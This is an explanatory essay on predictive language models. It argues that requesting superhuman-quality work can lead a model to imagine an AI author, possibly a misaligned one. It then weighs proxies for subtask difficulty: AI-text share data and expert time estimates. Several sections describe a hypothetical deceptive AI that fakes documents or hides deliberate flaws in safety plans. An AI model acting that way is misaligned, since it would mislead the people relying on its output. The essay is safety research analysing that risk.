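# Estimating whether a subtask is within human reach before asking a predictive model for it

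## Why the quality requested affects which author a predictor imagines

A predictor is an AI model that outputs what it expects to observe next, such as the likely continuation of a text, and pursues no goal of its own. The standard example is a large language model straight after pre-training, in which developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict each next word. To use such a model, a user writes the beginning of a document for it to continue, and if that beginning reads like a proof, the model will probably continue the proof.

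AI safety researchers are interested in predictors because a system that only predicts looks easier to use safely than one that pursues goals in the world. But to continue a text, a predictor has to predict what its author would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that the better the requested work, the more likely the predictor is to treat the author as an AI. That AI could be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people reading its output. One proposed safeguard is to split a hard problem into subtasks and request only those within human reach. Someone then has to judge how hard each subtask would be for people before requesting it.

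### How a prompt works as evidence

Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor's training data to the output of a camera, by which they mean any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, that process starts with people and events, continues with what ends up on the internet, and finishes with the scraping and filtering that produce the training text. Predicting what the camera will show requires some model of the world in front of it. Rubi Hudson, a co-author, later described this more plainly in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024), where the model takes in a snapshot of the world, fills the gaps from prior knowledge, and outputs a probability distribution over future snapshots.

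Conditioning a predictor means giving it an observation, usually a prompt, and having it predict what would accompany that observation. The prompt is evidence that a certain text exists somewhere in the world, and the predictor continues the text to fit the kind of world most likely to contain it. The predictor can also use an observation to infer facts about the past. For example, if somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

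A predictor can also draw the wrong conclusion from an observation when it lacks background knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a better-informed model would look for another cause, perhaps an earthquake.

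A user can condition a predictor only on observable information, which usually doesn't include who actually wrote a text. Adding the line "by a team of human mathematicians" to a prompt only supplies a byline, which can be false. More evidence of the same kind, such as dates, web addresses, and reviews by people with a reputation to lose, may help, but the predictor still has to infer who wrote the text.

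Inferring who wrote a text helps a predictive model guess the next word, even if it is trained only on that task. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Some contributors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. A model that ignored the differences between contributors would predict badly, because an article that has so far drawn only on the first set will probably continue to do so. The model can predict better by inferring the type of contributor from the opening lines, and a small network that Andreas trained on 10,000 such articles did encode the type.

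The same applies to ordinary text. Once a document has claimed that rutabagas are sentient, the next sentence depends on what else a person with that belief would say. "Author inference" here means the predictor's implicit judgement about what kind of writer, human or AI, produced the text. Hubinger and colleagues would add that a capable predictor also has to model the author's surroundings, since these heavily influence what people write.

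### From better work to an AI author

As AI improves, a predictor has two reasons to infer more often that an author is an AI. One is volume, since the more text AI systems publish, the higher the chance that any given document came from one. The other is quality, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with chess. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. The same moves could lead to either conclusion because the population of players who might have made them had changed.

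By Bayes' rule, the quality of a text is evidence about its author only if some possible authors are more likely than others to produce it. A request for a competent school essay barely changes the predictor's estimate that the author is human, since people often write competent essays. As the standard rises, fewer people meet it, and other explanations become more likely, even if they started out improbable. Hubinger and colleagues say the problem begins when a request goes beyond what humans are likely to do by default. No fixed level of human difficulty marks a safe request, because the level depends on the field and on how good the predictor estimates AI systems to be at that kind of work.

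An AI author need not be dangerous; a chess program, for example, has no harmful intentions toward anyone. Concluding that an AI author is misaligned takes a further argument. The paper's main example is a request for a full solution, dated one year from now, to the alignment problem, which is the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people intend. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce such a solution in a year, so a good predictor has to compare the probability that humans wrote it with the probability of other explanations, such as a deceptive AI writing a fake solution to manipulate readers.

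A sufficiently powerful AI could fake almost any document, so as the request becomes more extraordinary, the probability that such an AI is already at work stays roughly constant while the probability of a human author falls. Suppose a predictor assigns such an AI a probability of one in ten thousand. It would still attribute a document that people would produce one time in a hundred to a human, but would attribute one that they would produce one time in a million to the AI. This can happen even if the training data contains no examples of a malign superintelligence, as long as the predictor gives the possibility some weight.

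Hubinger and colleagues themselves mention a way the argument could fail. Given remarkable research dated to the present, a predictor might infer a milder explanation, such as a world in which the research field is further along. Human authors would then remain the best guess, which would limit how strange the inferred world could get. The theory doesn't determine which explanation a given model would favour, because that depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which may differ a good deal from those of the person writing the prompt.

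### Why a modest predictor could still do harm

A natural reply is that a predictor can't write anything smarter than it is, so a model that isn't superintelligent should imitate a superintelligence poorly, and perhaps harmlessly.

Hubinger and colleagues answer by imagining an alignment researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. The researcher has only human abilities, but following their advice would still be foolish, and hundreds of such people could pose a serious threat. To imitate a malign author, a predictor needs only to represent the possibility that such AIs exist and might try to do harm, which people can already do. The imitation would be less skilled than the original but could still aim to do harm. A reader who asked for a safety plan could receive one with a deliberate flaw, hidden about as well as the predictor's abilities allow.

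How bad that is depends on how able the predictor is and how carefully people check its work, and the paper doesn't try to quantify it. For most of the discussion, the paper makes the deliberately severe assumption that merely looking at output the model attributes to a malign superintelligence is always fatal. It also considers accepting only machine-checkable proofs, which might be safe whoever the imagined author was. It rejects this because almost none of the outputs people want from a powerful AI come in a form anyone knows how to verify, and the checking procedure would probably have flaws too. If reading the answer may itself be harmful, checking it afterwards is too late, so people have to judge a task's difficulty before requesting it.

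### A theoretical argument, and its reception

All of this is reasoning from 2023 about what an accurate predictor would do. Hubinger and colleagues give a few samples from GPT-3.5, including an essay on AI that ended by crediting "an AI writer". They list the main empirical question as an open problem, which is how often a model attributes an expert demonstration to an AI and how often it does so for an amateur one.

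Hudson, still optimistic about the approach, wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* that discussion of the paper had been minimal and that most of its authors had moved on to other work. One commenter on that essay still regards a predictive system imitating a deceptive AI as a huge problem, provided future systems resemble present ones. Another calls the safety proposal extremely dubious, partly because it is hard to know what a given prompt conditions a model on, and partly because useful models probably need to represent the fact that they are AIs. A person can doubt that careful prompting will ever make a good safety strategy and still accept that high quality is evidence for an AI author.

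In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recalled that at the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-trained models would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would accidentally select a misaligned character. The first estimate covers misalignment from pre-training in general, so it is at best a loose guide to the narrower worry about which author a model imagines.

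The 2023 argument applies most directly to a pre-trained model continuing what is supposed to be human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, still describe pre-trained language models as predictors and prompting as a form of conditioning. On their account, post-training, a later phase, refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the model then predicts. They are unsure how complete the account is. If it is roughly right, a chatbot's author is an AI from the start, and modest requests won't turn it into a human, though they may still affect which kind of AI it is. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible, though uncertain, that models trained further on human feedback still behave like conditioned predictors.

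### Asking for less

The paper's simplest remedy, called "ask for less", is to request nothing better than a human would likely produce, on the premise that requesting anything better is unsafe.

How capable an output a user can safely request depends on how carefully they condition the model. Without special effort, Hubinger and colleagues expect requests to become unsafe as soon as they exceed what a median human would do. Careful conditioning might raise the limit towards what they label "max human", meaning any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, say five years. This involves choosing observations that make powerful AIs less likely in the world the model is predicting, such as news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Such news is itself improbable, which limits how much of it a user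 can add. No prompt helps if the task is beyond any conceivable human society, because the request essentially guarantees an AI author.

The range from median to max human combines two standards that are better kept apart. Human-achievable quality is what some person or group could reach, however rarely, while human-likely quality is what people reach often enough that a human remains the most probable author. The top of the range is defined by what is achievable, but a predictor infers the author from what is likely. In chess, for example, a grandmaster on the best day of a career may play so accurately that someone who saw the game today without the players' names might well guess that a computer played it. The same applies to work that would take an ideal team five years, since hardly anyone ever assembles such a team.

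The model's own ability sets a separate limit on what to ask for. Hubinger and colleagues advise staying right on the "capability elicitation frontier", which means asking for the best work the model can actually do and no better. If a model can write a sound survey of a field but can't make a discovery in it, a prompt for a historic breakthrough gets something of about the same quality as the survey, written up as a breakthrough. That prompt also raises the probability of an AI author, which adds risk. To find the frontier, Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a list of prompts that describe less and less likely achievements, measuring how the results improve down the list, and stopping when they no longer do.

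That procedure finds the model's limit but not the human limit. This hardly matters for a weak model, which reaches its own limit before the requests start to look beyond human ability. Once a model can do things that people seldom do, the human limit is the lower of the two, and finding it requires information about people.

### Splitting the problem

Asking for less leaves out the hard problems, which are the ones people most want solved. Users can try to recover some of what is lost by splitting a hard problem and requesting the pieces separately, such as a survey of known methods, a proof of one lemma, or the design of one experiment. Each piece is ordinary enough for a person to have written it, even if no human author would plausibly have written the finished solution. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version in which many separate predictions run in parallel, each covering a limited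 stretch of time. They warn that feeding one output into the next request makes a human author implausible again.

The plan works only if each piece really is human-likely, and a piece can look small while being very hard. A lemma may take one line to state and defeat everybody who tries it. Nobody can read the probability of a human author off the subtask itself, so the user has to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. There are four main candidates:

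- A completion-time estimate is an expert's judgement, made without timing anyone, of how long a qualified person would need.
- A baseline success rate is the share of attempts that meet the required standard when paid participants, known as baseliners, try the task under controlled conditions.
- A 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that a given AI completes half the time, and so gives an idea of how strong the rival authors are.
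- A difficulty rating is a score or category for how hard a task is, which may come from judges, from past results or from a model's prediction.

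## The quantity to estimate is the probability of a human author

The four proxies all concern human or AI ability. The user needs to know the probability the predictor assigns to a human author, which depends only partly on how hard the task is for people. It also depends on how much text of this kind comes from AI and how often AI work meets the requested standard.

### The odds of an AI author

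Suppose a prompt describes a kind of text, such as a proof in a mathematics preprint from 2026, and a standard that the text meets. Odds are the ratio of two probabilities, so if an AI author has a probability of 75% and a human author 25%, the odds of AI to human are 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

odds of AI to human author = (AI share of such texts ÷ human share) × (fraction of AI work reaching the standard ÷ fraction of human work reaching it)

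The formula follows from counting. In a pile of 10,000 such texts, the number of AI texts that reach the standard is 10,000 times the AI share, times the fraction of AI texts that are good enough. The number of human texts that reach it is calculated the same way. Dividing one number by the other cancels the 10,000 and leaves the formula.

Suppose the pile holds 10,000 texts, AI wrote 1% of them, and 30% of each group's texts meet the standard. Then 30 of the qualifying texts are by AI and 2,970 are by people, so the probability of an AI author is 1%, the same as AI's share of the pile. It would still be 1% if only one text in 10,000 from each group qualified. Under this formula, meeting a hard standard makes an AI author more likely only if AI meets it more often than people do.

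Suppose AI works still make up 1% of the pile, but the standard is higher, so that only 1 in 10,000 human works reaches it while 5% of AI works still do. The pile then contains five qualifying AI texts and about one by a person. The probability of an AI author is about 83%, even though people can do this task.

In the final case, the standard is the easy one again, but AI writes half the pile. Humans and AI each contribute 1,500 qualifying texts, so the probability of an AI author is 50%, even though the task is exactly as easy as in the first case.

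These cases show why human-achievable and human-likely quality differ. A standard is human-achievable if some human work reaches it, but human-likely only if the whole product is below 1. If AIs produce 1% of works, and 5% of AI works and 1 in 10,000 human works qualify, the product is about 5, so the standard is human-achievable but not human-likely. At that share, an AI becomes the more probable author once AI work is more than 99 times as likely as human work to reach the standard. At a share of 50%, any AI advantage is enough. A standard can therefore stop being human-likely without anybody getting worse at the task, as happened in chess.

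"More probable than not" is also a lenient test. A user who expects real harm from an AI author might want its probability below 5% (odds of 1 to 19). At a 1% AI share, AI work can reach the standard up to about five times as often as human work. At a 50% share, human work would have to reach it 19 times as often as AI work, which can't still be true of many useful tasks.

A prompt can raise the probability of a human author by narrowing down the people who might have written the text. Suppose it convincingly places the exceptional work in a leading journal, where 1 in 100 human papers reaches the standard. If the AI fraction stays at 5%, the probability of an AI author falls from 83% to about 5%. But any AI-written papers in that journal would probably be better than average too, so the AI fraction would rise.

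### Whose estimates count

Every number in the formula is the predictor's own estimate. A user with perfect statistics on who writes what could still misjudge the outcome, for example if the model's training data ended two years earlier. Hubinger and colleagues describe a user who conditions on a nuclear war to make powerful AIs less likely. If the model gives such a war an extremely low probability, it may assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI having produced the news of the war. Users could ask the model for its probabilities beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to work for predictions about the future, but think it could be much harder for alternative versions of the present.

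The date and source in a prompt change the probability of a human author, because the share of text written by humans varies with both. An essay dated 2019 almost certainly has a human author, but the date helps only if the model treats it as genuine. In an informal test, Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections when the report was dated to years without midterms. The model is old and the test was small, but the results give some reason to check how a model responds to a date before relying on the date.

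They suggest attaching the true date and web address to each training document, so that a prompt can set both in a format that was reliable in training. The model may still assign some probability to the label being wrong. An old date also rules out subtasks that build on recent work. A 2019 proof that extends a theorem from 2025 can't exist, so the model has to treat a prompt for one as something else, such as fiction or a forgery.

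### The floor set by an AI that may already exist

The shares cover ordinary AI authors, which have already written many texts. They exclude the malign AI that Hubinger and colleagues warn may already exist and could fake almost any document.

Let *e* be the probability that the predictor gives to such an AI, and *h* the probability that people would produce everything the prompt describes. If the AI can anticipate what users will ask for and arrange for it to appear, the described document is almost certain to exist in a world that contains the AI. The odds that the author is this AI rather than a human are then about *e* ÷ *h*, so the AI becomes the more likely author when *h* drops below *e*. In the earlier example, *e* was one in ten thousand, so the AI's probability is about 1% for the one-in-a-hundred document and 99% for the one-in-a-million document. If the AI would fake the document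 only a tenth of the time, the threshold for *h* falls to a tenth of *e*.

Adding evidence of human authorship doesn't help against an AI that would fake that evidence. Suppose a user adds signed endorsements that genuine work of this quality would attract half the time. A faking AI would supply them every time, so *h* halves and the odds that the AI is the author double. The same endorsements might still reduce the odds that the author is an ordinary chatbot.

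*h* differs from the fraction of human work in the odds formula, though the two are easily confused. If 1 in 10,000 human works reaches a standard and people make 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Such a request is far from the floor, although an ordinary AI may still be its most probable author. The floor matters when nobody anywhere is likely to fulfil the request, or when a prompt ties the work to one team and one week, so that only a few attempts count.

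Hubinger and colleagues give no figure for *e*. They think it could be quite high by the time anyone has built a predictor this powerful, if only because the model will have incomplete information about what AI labs are doing.

### AI authors and misaligned AI authors

The probability that a misaligned AI wrote a text is the probability that an AI wrote it times the probability that an AI author of such a text is misaligned. If the predictor assigns a 50% chance that a chatbot wrote a product description, and a one in a thousand chance that such a chatbot has a hidden aim, the probability of a misaligned author is one in two thousand. Near the floor, the AI is misaligned by assumption, so the second factor is close to 1. A very hard request with a 10% chance of an AI author could therefore be far more dangerous than an easy one with a 50% chance.

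Hubinger and colleagues give this difference less weight. They consider it fairly safe to predict articles by humans, even unusual humans, but firmly deny that the same holds for articles by AI systems. They discuss prompts that make the imagined AI more likely to be aligned, such as news that all the major labs have adopted a method of building AI that the user trusts. They see this mainly as a backup, because the user has to know of a good method. Also, if the model gives the method no chance of working, the news will instead raise its estimate of the probability of error or manipulation.

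At best, the four proxies help estimate whether the author is an AI, and none of them indicates whether an AI author would be misaligned.

### How much text AI writes now

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of AI text on the web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages a crawler can reach contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that is a major source of training text for language models. They ran a detector called Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on the pages with English text. Binoculars scores how predictable a text is to language models.

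Both detectors make many errors, which Visokay and colleagues tried to correct for. Because the web contained hardly any AI text before 2022, they counted flags on older pages as false positives. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the older pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of the English benchmark texts written entirely by AI, but only 36% of those in other languages.

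The resulting 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Binoculars was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. Nobody has a labelled sample of recent web pages to measure how much that detector misses.

The share varies a lot by kind of page. It was 33% for English-only pages and 29.5% for .com addresses, but around 6% for .edu and .gov addresses. Since January 2025 the overall share has grown by about eight percentage points a year.

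Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and main detector but got a much lower figure, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. According to Pew Research Center, where they work, the detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for that, and assuming the detector again misses about 28% of AI text, raises the 10% only to about 13%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Bestvater and colleagues seem to have used a stricter cut-off, which would miss more AI text, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text.

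However, much of any crawl is old, while a request dated today is for a new text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages that gave a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of pages give a date. The marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles. Axios reported in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that about half of those published since early 2025 were primarily AI-generated.

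For scientific papers, the answer depends heavily on what counts as AI-written. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, compared the frequency of words that language models overuse with the frequency expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. By December 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance somewhere, with a standard error of three points. The main assumption is that human word choice would otherwise have stayed on trend, but people may by now be picking up these words from AI or avoiding them. In astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share at 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. This share includes papers whose authors used a model only to fix the grammar in a single section.

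A paper that counts as assisted in this sense may still be almost entirely human work. A predictor continuing a paragraph has to infer who wrote that paragraph, so the share of short passages with signs of AI is more relevant than the share of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues found such signs in 68% of 255-word passages from Discussion sections but only 32% of those from Methods sections.

Mathematical proofs are close to the kind of subtask a user might request. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained detectors on passages from mathematics-heavy preprints of 2019 to 2021, paired with AI-written replacements. They set the threshold to flag about one human passage in 10,000, and the detector flagged even fewer in papers from before ChatGPT. In August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of proofs and 23.1% of ordinary prose in mathematics preprints. The true shares of AI-written text could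 be higher, because even at a looser threshold the detector missed about 6% of proofs by leading models. They could also be lower, because the detector sometimes flags text that a person wrote and an AI polished, although a version with a separate category for polished text put very few recent passages there.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used Pangram's commercial detector on the abstracts of computer science papers other than reviews. It classed 2.7% of the abstracts from 2023 and 23.3% of those from 2025 as AI-generated, and had no false positives on the papers they checked from 2020 to 2022. A second method, based on adjective frequencies and corrected for false positives, gave 18.9% for 2025. Whole papers can also be mostly AI-written. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the machine-learning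 conference NeurIPS rejected 18.4% of the submissions to its 2026 position-paper track for substantial AI use.

These figures go out of date quickly. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found that mathematics preprint submissions doubled within a year, part of a general rise after the release of models that can work on their own for long periods.

For some of these shares, the table gives the largest advantage AI can have before it becomes the more probable author. An advantage of 3 means AI work reaches the standard three times as often as human work.

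| Kind of text | AI share | Largest AI advantage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .edu web pages, August 2026 | 6.1% | 15 | Visokay and colleagues |
| Proofs in mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 17.6% | 4.7 | Huang and colleagues |
| All crawlable web pages, August 2026 | 24% | 3.2 | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only web pages, August 2026 | 33% | 2.0 | Visokay and colleagues |
| New English articles and listicles, since early 2025 | about 50% | 1 | Graphite |
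| Discussion passages in biomedical papers, December 2025 (any assistance) | 68% | 0.5 | Holzwarth and colleagues |

For an easy request, which AI and people fulfil equally often, the probability of an AI author equals the AI share. If a prompt asks for a plain survey of known methods, written as a new English web article, the predictor's starting probability of an AI author should be between a third and a half, assuming its estimates match these measurements. Asking for an even easier survey won't lower this probability unless people do the easier version better than AI does. Changing the stated source can lower it, since moving a page from a .com to a .edu address divides the odds of an AI author by about six.

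Developers could also try to remove AI text from the training data. If Open Pangram catches 72% of the AI text on English pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human text, deleting everything it flags would lower the AI share from 33% to about 13%. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can learn never to predict AI text only if the filter removes all of it.

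## Expert estimates of how long a person would need

An expert's estimate of completion time is the easiest of the four proxies to obtain, because nobody has to attempt the subtask. The user asks the model for the subtask only if the estimate is below a limit, such as eight hours.

Most of the evidence on expert time estimates comes from software, where companies need them for planning and billing and often record the actual hours. AI researchers also use these estimates to describe how hard a test task is.

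### Asking for an estimate

SWE-bench tests AI coding ability on real issues, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of its tasks, with three reviewing each task separately. They judged whether the description was clear and the automatic tests were fair. They also estimated how long a developer would take to decide on a fix and write it, choosing from four brackets: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

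OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks that passed the checks and named the set SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 39% of the 500 are in the lowest bracket, 52% in the second and 8% in the third, with only three tasks in the top one. The original human fixes were larger in the higher brackets, averaging 5 changed lines of code in the lowest, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, but this problem doesn't affect the time labels.

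An expert's estimate depends on which worker the expert imagines. OpenAI's developers had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code and who could find the solution. OpenAI warns that a typical engineer would probably not solve every task, so each time bracket gives how long a person needs if they succeed.

The estimate also depends on a clear description of the task. The developers flagged 38% of the original tasks as underspecified. An ambiguous task can take different amounts of time depending on how it is read, so the user has to decide what counts as finished before asking anyone how long it takes.

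Brackets are quick to choose and don't suggest more precision than the expert has. But if the user's limit is two hours, a task in the one-to-four-hour bracket could be on either side of it. Turning a bracket into a number also takes some guesswork. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, used the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product. This gives 30 minutes for the second bracket and two hours for the third. The lowest bracket has no natural lower end, and METR's figure of 3.9 minutes corresponds to a lower end of one minute.

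### Estimates in METR's own data

METR needs human completion times to calculate its 50% time horizons. It prefers to time people, but for some tasks it has only an estimate. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks. Besides the task description, the researchers could look at trial runs that hadn't followed the full timing rules and at measured times for similar tasks.

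METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of these, or about 66 tasks, use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The measured times were missing or invalid, partly because too few people had succeeded at the tasks.

Estimates tend to replace timings for hard tasks. METR acknowledges, in a commentary by one of the original study's main authors, that most of its longer tasks have no timings, and that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort its picture of recent progress. Random errors distort the results much less, because METR fits a trend across tasks whose lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. A user deciding whether to request a single subtask can't average errors out, and will probably have the fewest comparable timings for the hardest subtasks, where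 an error matters most.

### Insiders and outsiders

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees rely on but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. For example, someone who maintains a piece of software may remember a similar bug from last year and know which file to open.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much context matters using real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers fixed the issues as part of their work, and skilled contractors who didn't know the repository then attempted some of them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Three of the issues took the maintainers five minutes each and the contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The 93-minute job was adding simple comments to ten files. A fourth issue took the maintainers 20 minutes and the contractors 113.

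The comparison has only those four pairs, and in one of them the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The fix from the contractor who took 113 minutes scored only 0.25 out of 1, meaning that it still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The exact ratios are unreliable, but a gap of at least fivefold in all four pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on six SWE-bench Verified tasks. Annotators had estimated that four of these would take under 15 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The annotators had estimated one to four hours for the other two, and both took between two and three hours. On this evidence, the annotators underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest tasks but not for longer ones.

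Fixed overhead could explain the pattern. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts at their own tasks and found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5–15 minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An expert who thinks only about the fix will leave out this time, which matters less on a three-hour job. The annotators' estimates may also have been right for the worker OpenAI told them to imagine. Brand and Denain point out that METR didn't specify how well its contractors knew the code, and that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions.

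A user therefore has to choose whose time to estimate, and the natural choice is the kind of person the prompt presents as its author. The relevant time is the maintainer's five minutes if the prompt looks like a maintainer's note to colleagues, but closer to the contractor's 81 minutes if it looks like a stranger's answer on a public forum.

### Bias and spread in forecasts

Estimates can have both bias and spread. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, which users can correct if they know about it. Spread is the scatter that remains after that correction. Errors in duration tend to multiply rather than add, so it's convenient to express spread as a factor. If the spread is a factor of 2, about two thirds of tasks take between half and twice the corrected estimate.

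One of the largest public records of task estimates comes from a small British software company. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) analyses about 10,000 estimates that 22 of the company's developers made between 2004 and 2014, together with the hours the tasks took. In most cases the same developer made the estimate and did the work.

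The bias depended on the length of the task. Tasks with a one-hour estimate took 1.1 hours (geometric mean), while tasks with a 100-hour estimate took only 38. Jones and Cullum fitted the formula

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

By this formula, estimates of about two hours are right on average, while shorter ones are slightly too low and longer ones are too high. A four-hour estimate corresponds to about 3.7 actual hours.

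The high estimates were partly deliberate. Cullum, who ran the company, recalls that customers minded late work far more than early work, so the developers generally added a margin of 5–20%. Companies bidding for a contract have the opposite incentive, since a low estimate helps them win it. A user who hopes to get a subtask cleared has a similar incentive to estimate low, which is a good reason to have someone else make the estimate.

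If the actual times follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), the averages determine their spread. The arithmetic mean is then exp(*σ*²/2) times the geometric mean, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and the spread factor is exp(*σ*). For one-hour estimates, the two means were 1.36 and 1.1 hours, which implies a spread factor of about 1.9. For 100-hour estimates, they were 63 and 38 hours, which implies about 2.7.

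Accuracy varied with the person estimating, the project and the use of round numbers. Six values made up 54% of the estimates. Seven hours, the length of the company's working day, was a popular answer, while hardly anyone chose six. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, found the same three influences in 61,817 tasks from 45 other projects. A number mentioned in the question can also affect the answer. Jones and Cullum cite an experiment that asked people whether they wrote more or less than a certain number of lines of code per hour. Varying that number between 1 and 200 shifted the average answer by 72 lines. Telling an expert that the limit is eight hours may have the same effect, so it is better not to mention it.

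Practice did not help much. Allowing for experience barely improved Jones and Cullum's predictions, although Cullum thought accuracy improved during periods of heavy development. Two employees who consistently estimated too low worked in client management and sales, where nobody compared their estimates with the results. People who estimate subtasks for a predictor will usually lack this feedback too, because once the model has written the answer, nobody finds out how long a person would have taken.

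*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test, a METR trial with 16 software developers who had an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers completed 246 issues. For each one, they forecast how long they would need with and without AI tools, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI.

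The developers' forecasts were nearly unbiased for work without AI. They forecast an average of 106 minutes, and the published averages imply that the issues took about 101. With AI, they forecast 87 minutes, but the issues took about 135, or 55% longer. They predicted their own work well under familiar conditions but misjudged the effect of a new tool. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them time.

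The tools are now old, and METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes data from a follow-up trial as unreliable for judging the current effect of AI tools. The lesson is to ask experts explicitly how long the task would take without AI. They may find this harder to judge as fewer of them work without it.

The forecasts in the trial had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times when developers worked without AI, and 0.64 when they could use it. The first figure means that the forecasts accounted for about 35% of the variation in the times. Jones and Cullum's formula accounted for over 70% of the variation, measured on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't show that the company's developers were better at estimating, because their tasks ranged from under an hour to hundreds of hours, whereas METR had asked for issues of ideally no more than two hours.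 It is easier to tell an hour's work from a week's than one hour's from two. For the same reason, an estimate will be least useful for subtasks close to the user's limit.

All these figures cover only finished work. The developers in METR's trial abandoned 11 issues because they turned out to be too hard. Each had a forecast but no actual time to compare it with, so the measured error excludes all 11. For a user who wants to know whether people can do a subtask at all, the worst mistake is to forecast a completion time for work that proves too hard, and the developers who did so were experts on the code.

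Some of the spread comes from differences between people rather than from the estimator. When several people succeeded at the same task, METR found that the arithmetic mean of their times was about 25% above the geometric mean. If the times are log-normal, that implies a spread between people of about a factor of 2. Even an expert who knew the typical time exactly couldn't predict one person's time more precisely than that.

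### The chance of exceeding the limit

Suppose an expert estimates four hours for a subtask and the user's limit is eight. If times are log-normal, the chance that the task really takes more than eight hours depends on a single number:

*z* = log(limit ÷ expected time) ÷ log(spread factor)

*z* is the distance between the expected time and the limit, measured in standard deviations. With no bias and a spread of a factor of 2, *z* is log 2 ÷ log 2, or 1. A normally distributed quantity is more than one standard deviation above its average about 16% of the time, so the chance of exceeding the limit is about 16%. With a spread of a factor of 3, *z* falls to 0.63 and the chance rises to 26%. Both spreads seem realistic, judging by the software records.

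The user corrects for bias by replacing the four hours with the average time such a task really takes. The table shows this correction for some of the biases described above.

| What a four-hour estimate means in practice | Chance of exceeding 8 hours, spread factor 2 | Chance of exceeding 8 hours, spread factor 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 hours (formula from Jones and Cullum) | 13% | 24% |
| 4 hours (no bias) | 16% | 26% |
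| 6.2 hours (55% longer, as with AI tools in Becker and colleagues) | 36% | 41% |
| 20 hours (an insider's estimate for work that an outsider does, at five times as long) | 91% | 80% |

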